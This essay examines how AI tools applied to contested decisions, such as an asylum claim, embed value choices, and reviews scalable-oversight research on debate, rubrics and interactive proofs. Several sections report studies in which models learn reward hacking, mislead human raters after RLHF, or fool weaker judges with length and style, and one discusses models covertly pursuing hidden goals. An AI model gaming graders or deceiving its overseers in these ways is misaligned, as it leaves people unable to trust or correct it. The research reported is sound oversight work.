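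Developers need to hear from caseworkers about recurring errors, such as a mishandled calendar. They also need to see how the office works, or they may design the tool around their own assumptions about the job. Claimants can correct things that nobody in the office would notice. If the office sent Miriam the AI's list of discrepancies before the decision, she could explain how she had converted the date, which no colleague or second model could do.

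## Who should set the standard that an AI applies?

Miriam could correct a mistake in her own file, but she could not change how heavily the AI counts a discrepancy against other claimants. That weight is part of the standard the AI applies, and only someone with authority over the whole system can change it. Even careful review of individual outputs does not change the standard.

### How values enter a system

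The developer of an asylum tool first has to choose what it estimates. It could estimate whether a claimant is telling the truth, whether a caseworker would grant the claim or whether a tribunal would allow an appeal, and each would rank claimants differently. A model trained on decisions from a strict period will also learn to be strict. If the developer instead pays people to rate transcripts, former caseworkers and refugee lawyers will probably disagree about Miriam's transcript, and using the majority rating as the gold label discards the minority view. People also set the score below which the tool recommends refusal and write its instructions, including whether a summary should cover a claimant's explanations as well as any inconsistencies.

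If the tool uses a general language model, the company that built the model has made further choices before the agency writes any instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, though it acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o the Home Office uses, has a similar document called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. If an agency asks one of these models whether a claimant sounds credible, the answer partly reflects a company's view of how a general-purpose assistant should behave.

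### What a threshold trades

Suppose an office somehow knew which of 1,000 claimants were telling the truth, and tried three thresholds for its credibility score. The tool recommends refusing anyone who scores below the threshold.

| Threshold | Truthful claimants refused | False claims granted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 50 | 90 | 130 | 220 |
| 60 | 180 | 80 | 260 |

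Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 turns away 40 more truthful claimants and stops 70 more false claims. Raising it again to 60 turns away another 90 truthful claimants and stops 50 more false claims. An office that considers the two errors equally bad should choose 50, which has the fewest errors in total. If it thinks a wrongful refusal is more than 1.75 times as bad as a wrongful grant (70 ÷ 40), it should choose 40. It should choose 60 only if it thinks a wrongful refusal is less than about 0.56 times as bad (50 ÷ 90).

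The office in this example has perfect data but cannot determine from it how many wrongful grants are as bad as one wrongful refusal. Records of past decisions might show the ratio that officials had been using, but not whether it was right.

The law already settles how to weigh some mistakes against each other. Deciding on the balance of probabilities whether Miriam belongs to her church treats a mistake in either direction as equally bad. The test for persecution on return is far more protective, because a one-in-ten chance is enough. That trade-off makes sense if leaving one person to be persecuted is at least nine times as bad as protecting one who would have been safe. Lawmakers and judges chose these standards, which no statistician could have calculated. But a credibility score of 50 may not represent a 50% probability, and without known outcomes nobody can check which probability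 it represents. A contractor who picks the score threshold may therefore unknowingly weigh the mistakes differently from the law.

### Choosing whose judgements count

One way to make the choice of raters explicit is to predict how each rater would judge a new case and then decide which raters' predicted judgments to count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning* with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

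The model combines a language model, which represents a comment's content, with a recommender system like those that predict which films a viewer will like. It uses both a rater's groups and their past ratings, so its predictions can differ among women or among conservatives. The user describes the 12 jurors, for instance six women and six men. The software draws many matching juries from the pool of raters, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

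It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and the model predicts that jurors from one group would rate it 0.5 and jurors from another would rate it 2. A jury with nine seats for the first group and three for the second averages 0.875, so the comment stays up. With seven and five, the average is 1.125 and the comment comes down, which shows the website's owner that the decision depends on two seats.

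Jury learning's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. A version given the raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81. The standard model's error was much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 designs the researchers could analyse, non-White jurors' share of seats was 2.9 times their effective share in the original data. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications, which shows that the choice of raters matters. Because there was no answer key, it does not show that the new classifications were better.

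A child protection office could use the method to see whether parents in poor districts and social workers would set different thresholds for neglect. However, the jurors are only predictions of how real people would judge. Those people never see the new case or hear each other's arguments, and most of them rated only about 20 comments. Somebody also has to choose the jury, and an agency that wanted more refusals could choose strict raters. The method would at least record that choice, which an ordinary majority vote does not.

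### Asking the public for principles

In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe this process as a success but consider the 20 years it took a serious drawback.

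Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a much faster method. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers kept 275 proposals after removing duplicates, nonsense and rules they could not train the chatbot to follow.

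Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72. If 95% of one group but only 40% of the other agreed, the score was 0.38, even if most participants agreed with the statement. This method gives a large group less power to outvote a small one.

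The cut-off was about 0.723, so the first of these statements would just have missed it. The researchers set it by taking the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They acknowledge that the threshold had no "true" reference point. They reworded the selected statements as instructions, turning "AI should be respectful", for example, into "Choose the response that is most respectful".

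Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their concepts, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used them noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

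Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. A more important gap for contested decisions is that participants voted on each principle separately, which left the model to decide what to do when two of them conflicted. Nearly everyone might agree that officials should give claimants the benefit of the doubt and also that they should not reward false claims. Miriam's caseworkers could both accept these principles and still disagree about her because they weigh them differently. A public process for an asylum tool would have to ask people about such conflicts directly, perhaps by showing them the threshold table and asking which row they would choose.

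Developers have continued to consult the public while keeping the final decision for themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with the Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. People inside and outside Anthropic, along with several Claude models, contributed to the new constitution it published in January 2026. Anthropic also asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

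### Finding words that a group accepts

Voting on statements shows which ones people already support, whereas in a discussion they may change their minds or find a compromise. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people who reason together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

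People usually took part in groups of about five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used those criticisms to draft new statements for another vote.

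Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. Group members' views also moved closer together. As more members took the same side of a question, the gap between the shares on each side grew by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change when people only read each other's opinions.

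People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. The system did not simply write down what most people thought, although members' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also recruited 200 people, representative of the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region, for three one-hour online sessions. On one question, the share who thought Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that slanted AI statements had caused such shifts. But the participants heard no experts and did no fact-finding, so a government would have little reason to treat 51% as the public's informed view. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise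 points out that the system looks for common ground among people who are already informed and does nothing to inform them.

The rule for counting votes is a further value choice. Suppose four members would rate statement A at 6 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement B at 4. Adding up the ratings favours A, by 25 to 20, but a rule that considers only the least satisfied member favours B. Tessler and Evans's follow-up describes the counting rule as a transparent lever that a designer could use to give minorities more influence. That is an advantage over asking a chatbot to summarise a debate, but somebody has to decide how much influence minorities should have.

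Critics question whether agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. An agency that needs a threshold would find a well-written account of the disagreement useful as evidence, but would still have to choose a number.

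The system was also meant to allow many more people to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but they might not change their minds as their representatives did, and they would have less reason to accept the result.

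### Who is missing from the room

A representative sample of a country leaves out many of the people whom an asylum standard affects most. Miriam was not living in Britain when anyone there could have asked her opinion, and a random sample of 200 residents might include no refugees at all. Huang and colleagues balanced their sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. An organiser can reserve places for refugees, as the moderators reserved jury seats. But no number of places is neutral, and other residents could object that the organiser's choice of participants had decided the answer.

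Averages can also hide a minority that the designers have not looked for. *Collective Constitutional AI* protected the two groups that its software found. If each group had 500 members, and 50 people in one group opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.9 (0.9 × 1) and easily pass. Those 50 might be the only people the rule would harm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Better counting rules help, but Miriam's protection against a hostile majority should not depend on how software groups voters. The Refugee Convention and the courts limit what any majority may decide about her, and a publicly chosen standard would have to stay within those limits.

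### Approval before use

Public input is of little use if an agency can adopt a tool without it. Green proposes two stages of institutional oversight. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human review it promises will work. It should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or does not suit the decision, even with a person checking the results. Second, the agency would have to publish its justification, and it could not use the tool until the public had a chance to review that justification and a democratic process approved it.

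Green also wants evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions. Taken strictly, this might rule out every tool for contested decisions, because nobody can measure the improvement. It would also favour the existing system, which never had to meet the same requirement and in which the result may depend on which caseworker gets the file. A fairer test would compare the tool with current practice on things an agency can measure, such as how often two caseworkers disagree with and without it. The agency would also have to publish the target, the source of the labels and the results at other thresholds, so that whoever approves the tool could see how it trades one kind of error against another and reject that trade-off.

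The people who approve and supervise the tool may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows a solution from democratic theory. Constitutions provide for elections, divided powers and courts because officials may abuse their power, and citizens can trust a government more because these checks exist. Laux would design the oversight of AI on the same assumption. Overseers would have to justify their decisions and serve limited terms, their roles would be separated, and outsiders would check their work.

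In an asylum office, a manager who has to meet a target for the number of decisions should not set the threshold for deciding cases automatically, because the target is easier to meet when the tool settles more cases. A panel whose members rotate every few years could set it instead, and an outside body could test the tool on files that neither the panel nor the vendor has chosen. Rotation may remove members just as they begin to understand the system. These arrangements guard better against self-interest and carelessness than against an assumption that everyone involved shares.

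### Keeping the standard open to change

Approval of a tool can go out of date when the law changes, as the law did for gay claimants after *HJ (Iran)*. If the agency only sets a review date, the tool stays in use even if nobody reviews it. An expiry clause ends the approval on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The difference matters for a department like the Home Office, which has often accepted recommendations without carrying them out.

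Suppose approval for an asylum tool lasts two years. To renew it, the department has to publish what it has learned from appeals and random reviews, and explain why the threshold should stay the same. Renewal could become a formality if the department can no longer manage without the tool, so it would need to keep enough caseworkers who can prepare whole files themselves.

A tool can also change before its approval ends, since the vendor may replace the model while the agency keeps the same instructions and threshold. Caputo suggests requiring a new public process whenever an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions that courts and others could check. To test an update, an asylum office could run 1,000 old files through both versions. If 80 recommendations changed and 70 of those went from grant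 to refusal, the update would have made the standard stricter, even if no one intended it.

### Parliament's job, and the use of vagueness

One could object that a country already has a parliament to settle disagreements about values. Voters can remove MPs but not the members of a citizens' panel or the raters in a dataset. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of the most advanced AI. There is a case for such independence on a worldwide question, but it is less attractive for a national asylum standard, because people who are refused protection need to know which minister to blame.

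But Parliament will not debate how many points to deduct for a muddled date. If it leaves such details to the department, a contractor may end up deciding them unless a public panel does. Parliament and the panel can work together if the panel advises on the trade-offs, the minister proposes and defends a standard, and Parliament approves the choices that affect many claimants. The minister should also have to explain any departure from the panel's advice.

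A harder objection is that legislators may have left a standard vague on purpose. Legislators who can't agree on a definition of "persecution" can still pass a law that uses the word, and leave officials and courts to decide what it means in each case. Green notes that public policies often have ambiguous and conflicting goals, and that discretion lets officials balance them in context. Writing a precise definition for an AI would reopen the dispute that the vague word had settled, and one side would lose.

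Members of the public may push for precision too. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people software for exploring two unfamiliar bills about AI. When asked what they would change, most wanted to know how the provisions would apply, including what a bill covered and who would enforce it. Such questions can expose gaps left by carelessness, but also gaps without which the law could not have passed.

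Leaving the AI's instructions vague would not preserve the compromise. When hundreds of caseworkers apply the word "persecution", some read it generously and others strictly, so neither side in the original dispute wins completely. A single model given the same word without a definition will tend to apply much the same reading to every claimant, and no legislator will have chosen that reading. An agency that wants to keep the compromise has to leave that part of the decision to people and accept that they will sometimes disagree. If it can't accept that, it should ask Parliament to define the word before it seeks an AI tool.

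## Can AI help people check judgements they cannot verify alone?

Suppose an asylum office has an agreed definition of persecution, and an AI applies it to Miriam's claim in a 40-page analysis. Her caseworker can check some of the dates, but may not be able to tell whether the analysis as a whole is sound. AI developers have the same problem when they train models to do work that is too long or too specialised for their staff to judge. They call it scalable oversight, and most proposed solutions use AI to help people supervise AI.

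### Training without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that this works well where there is a ground truth. Software can compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run a program the model wrote to see whether it passes its tests. A wrong answer gets no reward, however well the model presents it.

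Nobody can test a refusal letter like this, so developers use substitutes. They may ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the score. Or they may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an AI grader marks as met or unmet. Suppose a rubric for refusal letters gives 2 points for stating both dates, 3 for stating the legal test and 5 for dealing with the claimant's explanation. A letter that does only the first two scores 5 out of 10.

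These methods reward whatever the grader approves of. A model can learn to raise its score without doing better work, which developers call reward hacking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on human approval became better at persuading people of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and working programs, accuracy rose while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers also grew much less than with training on human approval.

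Rubrics have similar problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, then had three stronger models re-mark the criteria it seemed to have newly learned to satisfy. When a weaker model was the grader in training, the share of these medical criteria that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was accepting answers that met only part of a criterion. A grader that does this might give a refusal letter all 5 points for mentioning Miriam's calendar, even if the letter gave no reason why the calendar did not explain the dates.

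The better grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. On the medical questions, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time, while judges without it preferred the original's 78.4% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised mistakes or padding. The AI judges' marking matched human experts' about as well as experts usually match each other.

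### Why errors gather where reviewers don't look

In a paper for the AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents would help estimate whether the next model is covertly pursuing its own goals. If it seemed safe, that model would help assess its successor. The researchers argue that this could produce false confidence even if no agent tried to deceive anyone, because the research depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly.

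Training on human feedback removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an AI's draft letters contain 60 wrong dates and 40 serious omissions, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong dates but only 20% of the omissions. If training eliminates everything they catch, 6 wrong dates and 32 omissions remain. The same reviewers, who caught 62% of the original errors, would catch about 31% of the remaining ones. An office that judged the letters by how many errors its reviewers found would therefore overestimate the improvement.

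Bowkis and colleagues give four more reasons why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones. The errors may not resemble the mistakes reviewers are used to. AI agents that share training data tend to make related mistakes, so one agent's work is a poor check on another's. Agents produce so much that reviewers have to hurry. Finally, the agents may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

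Most of this also applies to the factual parts of public decisions. An asylum office that trains a model on its caseworkers' approval should expect the remaining factual errors to be ones caseworkers overlook. Arguments that nobody can follow are less of a threat, because the office owes Miriam reasons that she and a judge can understand, and it should reject any others even if they are correct.

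Only AI research involves a chain of models approving their successors, or the fear that one mistaken assessment could release a system nobody can control. A wrongful refusal may be catastrophic for Miriam, but the office can still correct its tool before the next claim if it discovers the fault. The argument also assumes there is a fact to get wrong, such as whether a model has hidden goals. On a question like what ought to count as persecution, training a model on reviewers' approval would instead pull it towards the views they already hold.

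### Breaking a judgement into parts

One way to supervise a difficult judgement is to divide it into smaller questions, have people check the answers, and combine the results. In Miriam's case, one question might be whether a calendar conversion turns March into May. A caseworker could check that without reading all 40 pages of analysis.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts of a divided task will still need judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Dividing the task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Judging how much an honest person's dates might vary is probably easier than judging whether Miriam is honest. But someone must still judge whether the treatment amounts to persecution, which is no easier than before.

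Combining the answers can also introduce errors, even if each answer is correct. Suppose a caseworker starts with even odds that Miriam is lying, and Miriam gave three inconsistent dates, each twice as likely from a liar as from an honest claimant. If the three were independent, the odds of lying would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. If they all came from the same calendar mistake, they would count as one piece of evidence, and the odds would be 2 to 1, or 67%. Treating them as independent would then make the caseworker far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine evidence that overlaps like this.

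*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments for a few rounds. A person or a weaker AI then picks the winner, and developers can use the result to train the debaters. Supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If one system says that Miriam never explained her dates, the other can cite the page where she did, and the caseworker only has to read that page.

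Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 507 people (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. In one experiment, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which was sometimes the false one. The researchers also calculated how groups would have done by voting.

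| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people judging alone, but they still did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Discussing the debate with others afterwards did not improve their accuracy further. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of three AI judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus.

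Style can also sway a human judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study included only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average trick may have less effect. However, training debaters to win would select for the tricks that work.

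Training by debate has had some success in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as it learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. But in early trials the critic also learned to fool the judge, by writing at great length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, though a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

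All these experiments used questions with known answers. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Kenton and colleagues include "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but success in mathematics is weak evidence for that use. A critic can show that a step in a proof is wrong, but if two systems debate whether years of police shouting at worshippers amount to persecution, both may be arguing honestly from accurate facts. The hoped-for advantage of truth would then favour neither side, and better style could decide the result.

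### Questioning one system

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak "verifier" can test claims made by a powerful but untrusted "prover". In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions that are likely to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues adapt this method for a person questioning a language model, and allow for the person making mistakes.

In one example, an AI says a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, a random check finds the problem 1% of the time, or 0.9% if the organiser carries out only 90% of checks correctly. Each check then has a 99.1% chance of missing the problem, so the schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks to keep the chance of accepting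 a bad one below 5%. In each of those checks, the organiser could also fail a good schedule by mistake.

Random checks are much better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. If a fifth of the statements in a long AI analysis of Miriam's claim were false, 14 accurate random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one statement were false, the same checks would probably miss it. They also could not reveal an omission unless the office had a list of what the analysis should contain.

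Zhang and colleagues had one AI question another, with no human participants. On 198 difficult science questions, they told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner accepted it 6% of the time. This rose to 9% when they also told the answering model that its questioner was weaker, though the difference may be due to chance. But questioning helps little when the questioner knows too little to recognise a bad reply. On a harder set of questions, where the answering model was trying to be right, the same questioner accepted 32% of its wrong first answers and only 25% of its correct ones.

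Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover contested judgements, because these have no definite truth value. Other researchers are looking for ways to rely on as few human judgements as possible. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for example, uses a single untrusted AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, formal work of this kind treats the human judgements it uses as the definition of what is correct. Two caseworkers who interpret "persecution" differently would therefore define correctness differently, and the method could approve opposite conclusions about Miriam, depending on which caseworker it consulted.

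### Ruling out wrong answers

Sometimes no single expert can identify the right answer, but each can reject answers within their own field. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such rejections to estimate how accurate an AI is. For each question with K possible answers, they pick one answer at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is right. If the specialist says no, they check whether the AI avoided the rejected answer. If q is the share of cases in which it did, its estimated accuracy is:

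accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and an AI that avoids the rejected one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The AI is then wrong in 30% of cases, and a third of its wrong answers match the one the specialist rejected, which gives the 10% of cases where it fails to avoid the rejected answer. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so at this level of accuracy an equally precise estimate requires nearly four times as many. On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers, so the test did not include specialists' mistakes.

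The formula assumes that exactly one option is right. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of label can be reliably defined when the boundary of the ground truth is ambiguous. The method also needs at least three options, because rejecting one of two is the same as choosing the other. An asylum office so could not use it to choose between granting and refusing a claim, but experts could still help narrow down the causes of Miriam's conflicting dates. An expert on her country's calendar might rule out a conversion error, and an interpreter who listened to the recording might rule out a mistranslation. If both did, faulty memory and invention would remain, and neither expert could tell which of them explained the conflict.

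### When models disagree

A way to look for errors that takes less computation is to measure how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have the second model read the answer and calculate how likely it would have been to write each word. The surprise score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, and a higher score suggests a mistake. For example, if the two words of an answer have probabilities of 50% and 2%, their geometric mean is 10% and the score is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

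This score picked out the wrong answer from a pair of one right and one wrong answer 73% of the time on a broad test of knowledge. The first model's own uncertainty did so only 59% of the time, because a model can be confidently wrong. A second model of the same size but from a different company often worked as well as a more capable one. But the method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. With one pair of similarly accurate models on trivia questions, the score was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

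Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. More accurate models also tend to share more errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). An office that bought the best models from three companies might therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

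When two models disagree about what Miriam said on page 12, the caseworker can check the page. If they disagree about whether her treatment was persecution, neither is necessarily wrong. If they agree, it may be because both learned from similar text and similar human raters.

### What the tools can offer on a contested question

For Miriam's file, an office could use random checks and a second model to look for factual errors in the analysis. In some cases, people would still need to read the whole transcript to find omissions that every model had missed.

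Debate could help locate a disagreement. The office could ask both systems to list the facts their arguments share and the premise on which they differ. Both arguments might include the fact that police regularly shouted at worshippers and sent them home, but differ on whether persecution requires physical harm. The caseworker could then have the systems redo their arguments with that premise reversed. If the conclusion changed, it depended on how the law is read, and the office could refer the question to whoever sets its standard. If the conclusion stayed the same, the systems had not identified their real disagreement.

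Like a two-sided brief, a debate can also give the caseworker the strongest argument for each side. The office should give both sides the same word limit, ban unexplained jargon and have the systems swap sides in some test files. If one system kept winning whichever side it took, its style would probably be influencing caseworkers.

The office should not treat the winning argument in such a debate as the answer. A caseworker who finds one side more convincing has made a decision and has to justify it under the law.
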